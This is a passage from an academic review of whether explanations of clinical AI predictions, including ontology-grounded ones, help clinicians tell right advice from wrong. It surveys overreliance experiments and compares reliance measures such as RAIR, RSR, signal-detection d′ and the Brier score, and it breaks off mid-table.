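People may skip a check that they are able to make. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five maze experiments with 731 participants. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted a path to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, that path ran through a wall. Highlighting made no difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, though the researchers had expected a benefit in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided. Explanations also reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and overreliance fell when correct answers earned more money.

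These conditions were favourable, because every error was visible and anyone could recognise it without special knowledge. The explanations still helped only in the hardest mazes, which suggests that a list of medical concepts won't help much with cases that a clinician can judge at a glance.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out the underlying choice as a formal model. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a person does better by accepting the advice whenever

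P(AI) > P(H) − λ

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, and λ is the cost of the person's effort. A clinician who would be right 85% of the time should still accept advice that is right 80% of the time if working out the case costs 0.10, since 0.85 − 0.10 is only 0.75.

The same arithmetic can show when an explanation is worth reading. Suppose that the effort of checking it subtracts 0.02 per case, and that checking exposes half of the model's errors, which the clinician then reworks from scratch. Over 100 cases, accepting everything yields 80. Checking exposes 10 of the 20 errors, which adds 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 and subtracts 2, for a total of 85.5. If checking exposes only one error in ten, it adds 1.5 and still subtracts 2, for a total of 79.5. The clinician would then do better to accept everything without checking, even though each check is quick and,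 as this example assumes, never leads to the rejection of good advice.

Designers can still try to make people think by using cognitive forcing, which interrupts users before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, participants followed it in 64% of cases with ordinary explanations and 48% with cognitive forcing. They found the correct ingredient in 8% of those cases with ordinary explanations and 27% with forcing, but participants without any AI found it in 49%. Across all the questions, forcing brought no significant gain over ordinary explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also reduced reliance on correct advice, so at least part of its effect was to lower acceptance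 whether the advice was right or wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that people found frustrating or cumbersome.

An explanation may even discourage checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and let them open the documents behind each verdict. Participants found these documents the most useful source of information. They used the documents less often when they also had an explanation in fluent prose, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. A clinician's equivalent of these documents is the chart and the patient. If a fluent explanation leads clinicians to consult the chart and the patient less, they will have less evidence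 against which to verify the model's output.

### Sounding competent

An explanation needs much less to persuade clinicians than to improve their reliance. It only has to look like something a competent colleague would write. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who read reasoning-like text from a language model tend to credit the model with understanding, and defer to it if they also regard it as a superior authority. The paper uses medicine as an example but doesn't test the claim experimentally.

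Some experimental evidence supports the link between wording and perceived competence. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), an image-classification study, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People might therefore also underrate a good model whose faithful explanations look odd. Lay readers in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) gave medical and wellness texts an average trust rating of 4.15, against 3.85 for financial texts. But those texts differed in content as well as vocabulary, and clinicians may be harder to impress with medical language because they read it all day.

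An explanation can also win trust through what it omits. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove that, when inputs are correlated, an explanation can match all of a model's outputs yet cite entirely different inputs from those the model uses. They then built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants were risky, and an explanation that omitted both but listed features such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation as when they saw the model's actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanation to mislead, and they measured trust rather than decisions. An ontology-grounded explanation could have a similar effect by accident, because it omits any input for which the ontology has no concept.

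Placebo explanations, which have the form of a reason but convey no information, test persuasion more directly. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to an experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with a small job, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, as did 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with a nutrition app that recommended salad for a person who disliked it. None of the 10 participants who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with 4 of 10 who saw a placebo and 4 of 10 who saw a real explanation.

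Groups of ten are too small to prove much, and later results are mixed. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people when to claim a US state pension. Participants found placebo and useful explanations equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made smaller errors in a later test. In a chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), placebo explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none. Shymanski and colleagues also note that Langer's participants accepted empty reasons mainly when the inconvenience was small. The effect may therefore be weaker when a patient's life is at stake.

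The persuasion account's central prediction is about decisions, and two experiments from 2026 measured separately whether people accepted right and wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people science and mathematics exam problems that most could not solve, along with AI answers, half of which were right.

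| Experiment | What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 70% | 60% |
| | Explanation | 75% | 62% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| | Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| | The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the car experiment, explanations significantly increased correct decisions, but only because participants accepted more of the advice, which was usually right. They became no better at overruling wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants that separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. This agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, but it made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Clinicians might similarly be more likely to accept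 a high-risk prediction when several diagnoses all point towards high risk, whether or not the prediction is right.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 21 percentage points, whether they saw arguments for and against the answer or the model's reasoning text. The two displays differed mainly in how readily people accepted any answer, right or wrong. These figures don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that only seeing arguments for and against the answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With 25 participants per group, even the improvement over the 8-point gap for the answer alone is uncertain.

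People without AI experience seem easier to persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), those who disagreed with the AI and then read a text explanation switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Across all explanation types, wrong advice misled 40% of participants without AI experience and 32% of those with it. But expertise may not prevent over-trust. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts in knowledge graphs (networks of linked concepts, much like ontologies) could over-trust wrong output when it came with helpful-looking visualisations.

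Plausible explanations can also fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of predictions about which Eurovision songs had won, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. This might be due to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If so, a list of fitting diagnoses would mainly reassure clinicians who already agreed with the model and have little effect on those who didn't.

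### Errors that an ontology can and cannot expose

How much verification could achieve depends on which errors the model makes. An error is visible if a faithful explanation in medical concepts would contain something a competent clinician could recognise as wrong, and invisible otherwise.

An explanation can reveal a model's error by showing that an irrelevant condition is driving the predicted risk. Suppose a 52-year-old man has a mild chest infection, and the model gives him a 40% risk of needing intensive care. The explanation attributes most of that risk to hearing loss. In the training data, staff may have recorded hearing loss mostly in frail, elderly patients, but this man has had it since childhood. His physician can see that his hearing loss has no bearing on his infection.

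A wrongly mapped code can also be visible in an explanation. Software might misread "MS" in a woman's record as multiple sclerosis when her cardiologist meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Her physician would notice a disease she doesn't have. It is less obvious whether the physician should overrule the model, because its estimate is suspect if it used the wrong code but may be fine if the mistake occurred only when software translated the explanation for display.

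Clinicians usually can't tell from an explanation that data are missing. For example, a model might give a low risk of blood clots to a man who is about to have a hip replacement and recently moved from another region. The explanation correctly lists his high blood pressure and arthritis, but his recent cancer treatment, which raises the risk, is in another hospital's records. A surgeon might learn of it by asking him, but the explanation gives no reason to ask. A separate list of missing inputs, which the FDA recommends, could help where the software can detect an empty field, but it can't flag a diagnosis that nobody at this hospital has recorded.

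A changed patient population is just as hard to detect. A model trained on patients with chest pain at a specialist heart hospital might overestimate the risk for a 40-year-old smoker at a general practice, where chest pain much more often has a harmless cause. Chest pain and smoking are sensible reasons for concern, but naming these concepts doesn't show whether the model has overestimated how much risk they carry at this practice.

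Biased training labels may be the hardest flaw for a clinician to notice, because the clinician may share the bias. Suppose doctors at a hospital have often misdiagnosed women's heart attacks as anxiety or acid reflux, and a model was trained on the diagnoses they recorded. A woman arrives with nausea and jaw pain, and the model gives her a low probability of a heart attack. The explanation cites her history of anxiety and reflux, as those doctors would have done.

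In the last two cases, the explanation could be perfectly faithful to a wrong prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also describes this combination in language models. Explanations may even make invisible errors harder to suspect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of energy forecasts, including some made from inputs unlike the training data. The explanations appeared to make readers less likely to flag those forecasts as unreliable. Because the readers were language models standing in for people, the result is a reason to test whether clinicians respond the same way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

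Invisible errors require other safeguards, such as testing the model on local patients. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further, arguing that the field should prioritize expert verification of outputs over after-the-fact explanation. Their argument is persuasive for invisible errors, but a physician won't learn from local testing that the software has misread one woman's valve disease.

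### Where the two accounts predict different results

Both accounts predict that clinicians will accept more correct advice. Both can also predict that clinicians will accept more wrong advice when the error is invisible in the explanation, because a clinician who carefully checks the reasons and finds them sound has grounds to accept the advice. The predictions differ most clearly for errors that are visible in the explanation.

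| Observation | If clinicians verify | If the explanation persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Acceptance rises where the reasons hold up | Acceptance rises |
| Wrong advice with a visible error | Acceptance falls | Acceptance rises |
| Wrong advice with an invisible error | Acceptance stays the same or rises | Acceptance rises |
| A sham explanation replaces the real one | The benefit disappears | The effect remains |
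| Clinicians know little about the condition | They catch fewer visible errors | Acceptance still rises |
| Clinicians are short of time | They check less, so the benefit shrinks | Acceptance still rises |
| Use of the patient's record | Clinicians look up the concepts in question | Clinicians consult it less |

Explanations may well help clinicians catch some errors while making them more likely to accept others, and a total can hide both effects. Suppose a model makes 20 wrong recommendations, 5 with errors that an explanation could expose and 15 with errors that it could not. Without explanations, clinicians accept 3 of the 5 and 9 of the 15, 12 in all. With explanations, they accept 1 of the 5 and 12 of the 15, 13 in all. Overreliance has risen slightly, even though clinicians now catch most of the errors in the first group.

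## How to measure calibrated reliance

An invented dataset makes it easier to compare the measures. A model gives yes-or-no advice on 200 cases and is right in 160 of them. Clinicians answer each case before seeing the advice, and may then change their answer. In the 160 cases where the model is right, their first answer is wrong, and so disagrees with the model's, in 60. In the 40 cases where the model is wrong, their first answer is right in 25 and matches the model's wrong answer in 15. Their first answers are therefore right in 100 + 25 = 125 cases (62.5%), compared with 80% for the model.

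Suppose three groups of clinicians all give these first answers. The first group then sees only the model's prediction, the second also sees a persuasive explanation, and the third sees the prediction with an explanation that helps them judge it (labeled "calibrating" in the tables). Clinicians who already agree with the model keep their answer.

| | Prediction only | Persuasive explanation | Calibrating explanation |
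|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to right advice (of 60) | 30 | 42 | 45 |
| Hold firm against wrong advice (of 25) | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Final answers correct (of 200) | 145 (72.5%) | 152 (76%) | 165 (82.5%) |

Both explanations raised accuracy, so both would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy. But the persuasive one also led clinicians to give up a correct answer in 15 of 25 cases, up from 10.

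### Trust scales

A trust scale averages people's ratings of statements about the system, but these ratings can stay almost the same while people's use of its advice changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and to rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", from 1 to 7. Average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, but people who saw explanations more often dropped a wrong first answer for correct AI advice (39% of the time, against 30%).

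In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not make the questionnaire a measure of calibrated reliance, because a rating of the whole system doesn't show which recommendations a clinician followed. Trust scales are still useful for finding out whether a display improves clinicians' opinion of a model without changing what they do.

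### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

It is 77.5% with the prediction only, 86% with the persuasive explanation and 82.5% with the calibrating one. The persuasive explanation comes out on top. The rate also includes the 115 cases in which clinicians had reached the model's answer by themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the switch fraction, which leaves those cases out:

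switch fraction = switches to the advice / first answers that disagreed with it

This gives 40 of 85 (47%), 57 of 85 (67%) and 50 of 85 (59%), so the persuasive explanation is again highest. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

Accuracy does, but it combines judgement with mere acceptance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how much accuracy acceptance can produce alone. Let A be the agreement rate and m the model's accuracy. People who can't tell right advice from wrong will accept the same share of each, so for yes-or-no decisions their expected accuracy is

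A × m + (1 − A) × (1 − m)

When m is 0.8, the expected accuracy with no discrimination is 0.2 + 0.6A, so every 10 points of extra agreement add 6 points of accuracy. At the agreement rates in the example, clinicians with no discrimination would score 66.5% with the prediction only, 71.6% with the persuasive explanation and 69.5% with the calibrating one. The clinicians in the example scored 6.0, 4.4 and 13.0 points higher, respectively. Accuracy was higher with the persuasive explanation than with the prediction only because clinicians agreed with the model more, even though their margin over indiscriminate acceptance was smaller.

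Switching at random raises accuracy here only because the model is right in 60 of the 85 disagreements. If the clinicians were more accurate than the model, the same persuasive explanation would probably lower accuracy.

Studies sometimes report accuracy under another name. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised a score called "appropriate reliance". The score counts how often participants accepted right advice and overruled wrong advice, which for a yes-or-no decision is the same as accuracy. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, often alongside more specific measures.

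Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, that shows where the observed accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible at the same agreement rate. With the persuasive explanation, clinicians reject 28 recommendations and their accuracy is 76%. It would be 66% if all 28 were right and 94% if all 28 were wrong, so Q = (76 − 66) / (94 − 66) = 0.36. Q is 0.38 with the prediction only and 0.57 with the calibrating explanation. An advantage of Q is that it can be calculated without first answers. Schoeffer and colleagues also recommend it for comparing studies whose models differ in accuracy, but this seems doubtful, because people who accept 85% of recommendations at random would score 0.2 with a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.3 with one that is right 70% of the time.

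### Weight of advice

Many clinical models give a number, and a clinician can move part of the way towards it. If I is the clinician's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

If a physician first puts a patient's risk of readmission at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 35%, she has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in their appendix. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this is the only common reliance measure that extends to numerical estimates. For yes-or-no answers, where a clinician either switches to the model's answer or doesn't, the average weight of advice is the switch fraction.

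The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A physician who starts at 39%, sees 40% and ends at 42% has a weight of 3. The absolute values also hide direction. If the physician in the first example had moved away from the advice, down to 5%, the weight would again be 0.75. Researchers should therefore keep the sign and decide in advance how to handle values below 0 or above 1.

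A high weight is appropriate only if the advice is good. If all the advice in a study is right, weight of advice measures acceptance and can't show calibrated reliance. Researchers can include some misleading advice and compare the average weights clinicians give to good and misleading advice, but a single risk estimate is rarely clearly right or wrong. If a patient with a 40% risk of hospital admission stays out of hospital, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong. The comparison is easier when researchers know why some of the advice is bad, for example because they gave the model another patient's blood results.

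### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues want to know what people do when the advice challenges their own answer. They define two proportions:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

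In the example, RAIR is 50% with the prediction only, 70% with the persuasive explanation and 75% with the calibrating one. RSR is 60%, 40% and 80%, respectively. The persuasive explanation raises RAIR but lowers RSR, while the calibrating one raises both.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether a clinician who gives the same answer twice is relying on the model. This makes sense, but it removes from both measures the 15 cases in which clinicians and model make the same mistake, and an explanation might have exposed some of those errors. More cases drop out when there are more than two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If someone first said influenza, the model said dengue and the patient had a cold, neither measure would include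 the case.

Either proportion can be misleading if reported alone. For example, clinicians who rarely change their answers, like the dermatologists in the skin-lesion study, will have a high RSR whether or not they can tell good advice from bad.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two proportions by dividing RAIR by 1 − RSR, the rate of switching to wrong advice. The result is 1.25 with the prediction only, 1.17 with the persuasive explanation and 3.75 with the calibrating one. This ratio can be high even for people who ignore nearly all advice. Someone who accepts 4% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 4, which is higher than the score with the calibrating explanation.

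### Signal detection

Signal detection theory offers a better way to combine them. Psychologists developed it to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice, counting acceptance of right advice as a "hit" and acceptance of wrong advice as a "false alarm". The theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less credible to the clinician, who accepts it if its perceived credibility exceeds a threshold. Right advice seems more credible on average, but some wrong advice seems more credible than some right advice.

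Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and it measures acceptance tendency:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. A lower c means the clinician accepts advice more readily.

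Among cases where clinicians initially disagreed with the model, RAIR is the share of right advice they accepted, and 1 − RSR is the share of wrong advice they accepted. For the prediction-only group, d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.40) = 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

| | Prediction only | Persuasive explanation | Calibrating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (RAIR) | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted (1 − RSR) | 40% | 60% | 20% |
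| Discrimination, d′ | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.52 |
| Criterion, c | 0.13 | −0.39 | 0.08 |

The persuasive explanation mainly lowers the criterion, by about half a standard deviation, while the calibrating explanation mainly improves discrimination. Accuracy, agreement and trust did not show this difference.

Converting results to d′ also helps interpret Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study. They argue that their explanations did more than raise acceptance, because RAIR rose from 30% to 39% while RSR showed no significant change (72% to 69%). This doesn't prove that RSR was unaffected, but their averages give a rise in d′ from 0.04 to 0.23 and a lower criterion. The explanations seem to have slightly improved discrimination as well as raised acceptance.

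*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a criterion for accepting advice that is too lenient for the stakes. The best criterion therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, the persuasive explanation in this example helps patients overall, since it prevents 12 rejections of right advice and causes 5 cases of following wrong advice. If following wrong advice is more than 2.4 times (12/5) as harmful as rejecting right advice, the explanation does more harm than good. A hospital could reasonably want a persuasive explanation for a low-risk reminder but not for a recommendation to stop anticoagulants.

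When a clinician accepts all or none of either the correct or the wrong recommendations, z is infinite, so d′ needs a correction. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes the usual one, which adds 0.5 to the number of recommendations accepted and 1 to the number of cases. For a clinician who accepts none of five wrong recommendations, the corrected rate is 0.5/6, or about 8%. With so few cases, the correction has a large effect on d′.

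Pooling data across clinicians can also make discrimination look worse than it is. Suppose one clinician accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and another accepts 40% and 10%. Each has a d′ of 1.03, but if they see equal numbers of cases, their combined rates of 65% and 35% give a d′ of 0.77. A regression model that allows for differences between clinicians avoids this problem.

The formula also assumes, as *Beyond AI advice* does, that the two distributions are equally wide. If they are not, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. Researchers can check this assumption by asking clinicians how sure they are about accepting each recommendation, which provides several thresholds instead of one. Some papers, including *Measuring the Human Contribution*, define a hit as catching an error, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

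### The dispute over "appropriate" reliance

Researchers disagree about which decisions count as appropriate, so the same behaviour can produce very different rates of overreliance. When clinicians see only the prediction, they end up agreeing with wrong advice in 25 of 40 cases, or 62.5%. Among only the cases where their first answer was right, the rate is 10 of 25, or 40%. Dividing those 10 cases by all 85 disagreements, as in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, gives 12%. A reader who compares papers without checking the denominators could mistake a difference in definition for a fivefold difference in overreliance.

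The 62.5% comes from what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which following any wrong advice is overreliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that a single decision made with AI support can't show reliance, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. The 40% comes from the view of Schemmer and colleagues, which meets this objection by requiring the person to answer once before seeing the advice. In the review, 10 studies took each view.

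The other two studies took the "technology dominance" view, which asks whether the system pulls people towards better or worse decisions. Casolin and colleagues give its measure of automation bias as an odds ratio:

automation bias = [s / (N − s)] / [h / (N − h)]

Here s is the number of switches from a right answer to wrong advice, h is the number of right answers kept against wrong advice, and N is the total number of cases. The ratio is 0.65 with the prediction only, 1.54 with the persuasive explanation and 0.23 with the calibrating explanation. A value above 1 means that switches to wrong advice outnumbered right answers kept against it. The ratio adds little to RSR, which uses the same two counts.

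Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate only if people with advice are more accurate than both the people alone and the model alone. Only the calibrating explanation meets this threshold, with 82.5% accuracy against the model's 80%. The threshold is a sensible goal for a finished system but a poor test of an explanation, because an explanation could greatly improve clinicians' judgement and still fail if the model alone remained more accurate than they were.

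Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, because the definition leads to contradictions. The prediction-only group scores 72.5% but would have scored 80% by always following the model, which suggests it relies on the model too little. Yet it also accepts most of the wrong advice, which suggests it relies on the model too much. Fok and Weld similarly distinguish between grading a decision by its outcome and by whether following the advice was the better strategy at the time. A physician who follows a model that is right in 95% of such cases has made a good decision even if the model is wrong about this patient.

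Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that people choose the model's answer when it differs from their own, which is the switch fraction. They compare accuracy, or any other score, with two reference points. The baseline is the better of always following the model and always following the clinician, here 80%. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them as well as that information allows. If this decision-maker could always tell which answer was right, they would err only in the 15 cases where both were wrong, and the benchmark would be 185/200 = 92.5%.

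Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best possible score for someone who sides with the model exactly as often as the clinicians did. When shown only the prediction, clinicians switched 40 times. If all 40 switches had been to correct advice, the clinicians would have made 165 correct decisions (82.5%).

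| | Prediction only | Persuasive explanation | Calibrating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (ideal: 71%) | 47% | 67% | 59% |
| Best possible accuracy at that level | 82.5% | 91% | 87.5% |
| Actual accuracy | 72.5% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Reliance loss, in points | 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Discrimination loss, in points | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The persuasive explanation brings clinicians close to the ideal reliance level but makes them follow the model in more of the wrong cases. The calibrating explanation halves both losses. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark (here 12.5 points) to make studies with different room for improvement easier to compare.

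This analysis can change what researchers try next. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did side with the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions, so warning people to trust it less would probably have achieved little.

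The benchmark is the weak point because it is 92.5% only if every error is detectable, and some errors cannot be detected from the explanation or the record. The discrimination loss then includes mistakes that no clinician could have avoided. Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound and suggest a lower one, calculated by grouping similar cases and choosing the better adviser for each group. An ideal decision-maker who knew only that the clinician and the model disagreed would always follow the model. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and dividing by the gap between them would be impossible because the gap would be zero.

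Discrimination loss also differs from d′. It rose by half with the persuasive explanation while d′ stayed about the same, because people who accept more advice have more opportunities to accept wrong advice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. Their framework requires a choice between the clinician's answer and the model's, so it doesn't cover a physician who settles on a risk between the two.

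The objection to grading by outcome matters much less when comparing groups in a study of explanations than when judging whether an individual clinician's decision was inappropriate. If every group judges the same cases, bad luck affects them all alike, and a difference in d′ between groups still reflects the information they were given with the cases.

### Probability estimates and the Brier score

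When clinicians state a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score can detect harm that accuracy misses. If the clinicians in the example are 80% sure of every final answer, a correct answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one 0.64. The average is 0.205 with the prediction only, 0.184 with the persuasive explanation and 0.145 with the calibrating one. But if the persuasive explanation also makes clinicians 95% sure, its score worsens to 0.219, which is worse than with the prediction only, although accuracy is still 76%.

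The score measures the quality of the final estimate, not reliance. A clinician who copies the model's probability every time gets the model's score, so researchers also need to report the scores of the model and of the clinicians' first estimates. The score can also mislead when events are rare. If 2% of patients die, predicting a 2% risk for everyone gives a score of about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the predictions don't distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

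A study of a model that gives risks should record clinicians' decisions as well as their risk estimates, because the estimates can't replace the decisions. Guo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated defendants' risk of re-arrest and also gave a yes-or-no prediction, with no fixed rule connecting the two. A clinician might similarly raise a patient's estimated risk from 20% to 35% and still not order a scan.

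### Choosing the measures

The best primary measure for most studies is d′ in cases where the clinician initially disagreed with the model, compared between clinicians who saw the explanation and those who did not. It most directly measures whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, and it doesn't automatically rise when clinicians accept more advice.

This method requires people to answer before they see the model's advice, and there are good objections to that. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people don't make an independent judgement before the advice appears, and that they may cling to an answer they have already given. Asking first may also change reliance. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the re-arrest experiment, people who had answered first were closer to the ideal reliance level but slightly worse at choosing when to follow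 the model.

If asking for a first answer would make the task too artificial, researchers can calculate d′ from final decisions on all cases. In the example, this gives 0.57 with the prediction only, 0.54 with the persuasive explanation and 1.32 with the calibrating one. These values also reflect what clinicians already knew. Clinicians who ignored the advice would still have a d′ of 0.64, because their own judgements disagree with wrong advice more often than with right advice. A single value therefore means little, but a difference between randomised groups is still informative.

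For data without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* infers acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. But it sets acceptance to zero when everyone in the control group gave the same answer as the AI, so a case in which nobody could have changed their mind counts as a rejection.

The biggest practical problem is likely to be too few wrong recommendations. With 60 and 25 disagreements, as in the example, the standard error of d′ for the prediction-only group is about 0.3, which is larger than the estimate itself, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. Few readers will have an intuition for a d′ of 0.25, so a report should always show the underlying counts.

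Several other measures should accompany it:

- **The criterion, c**, shows whether the explanation changed acceptance tendency. It has no correct value until someone decides how much harm each kind of error does.
- **RAIR and RSR** are easier for clinicians to understand than d′. Their weakness is that each group of clinicians selects its own denominators through its first answers. An expert who is rarely wrong at first contributes few cases to RAIR, and those cases are probably hard ones.
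- **Final accuracy**, alongside the accuracy of the model and of the first answers, indicates whether patients would benefit. It depends on how often the model is right in the test cases, which researchers often arrange artificially. A version that weights errors by harm is more relevant, but people will dispute the weights.
- **The Brier score** belongs in any study where clinicians give probabilities, with the weaknesses already described.
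- **Reliance loss and discrimination loss** help to explain why a group falls short. They are better suited to a secondary analysis, because they change with the assumed benchmark.

Agreement, switching and trust are worth reporting as descriptive measures, but they are not evidence of calibrated reliance. Weight of advice is also worth reporting as a descriptive measure if the study includes both good and bad numerical advice.

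All these measures are designed for a clinician who accepts or rejects one definite recommendation, or moves towards one number. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they don't suit language models, whose users may adopt part of an answer and change their questions as they go. A physician might accept a written explanation's account of a patient's kidney disease but reject its conclusion about the risk. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring acceptance of each component separately and recording whether people verify what they read. For an ontology-grounded explanation, researchers could log which of the listed concepts a clinician looks up in the patient's record. Looking up a concept doesn't guarantee a better decision, but if d′ improves and nobody has checked anything, verification probably isn't the reason.

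## What studies of ontology-linked explanations have found

Experiments on ontology-linked explanations have mostly tested prerequisites for calibrated reliance, such as whether people can read the explanation or whether it changes their estimates. Two studies of melanoma diagnosis went further by giving clinicians both right and wrong predictions, but neither compared the explanation with one built without an ontology.

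Most of these studies have small samples, which is normal in this field. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found that studies of explanations with clinicians typically have fewer than 25 participants. Over 80% of those studies used general-purpose methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, which do not need an ontology.

### Reading the explanation

Clinicians can't check an explanation they misread. Confalonieri and colleagues tested whether people read decision trees from Trepan Reloaded, which uses an ontology, more accurately than those from standard Trepan.

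The researchers recruited 63 volunteers from among students, friends and acquaintances. Of these, 28 had a doctorate and 47 already knew something about decision trees, but the researchers did not seek out clinicians. Twenty-nine volunteers saw trees about heart disease and 34 saw trees about loans. Each person worked with six trees, one small, one medium and one large of each kind.

In the classification task, participants used a tree to decide a case described in a short list of features. In the inspection task, they judged statements about the tree, such as whether a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan. In the empowerment task, they had to say what a person could change to get a different decision.

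| Task | Correct, standard tree | Correct, ontology-based tree | Mean time, standard tree | Mean time, ontology-based tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
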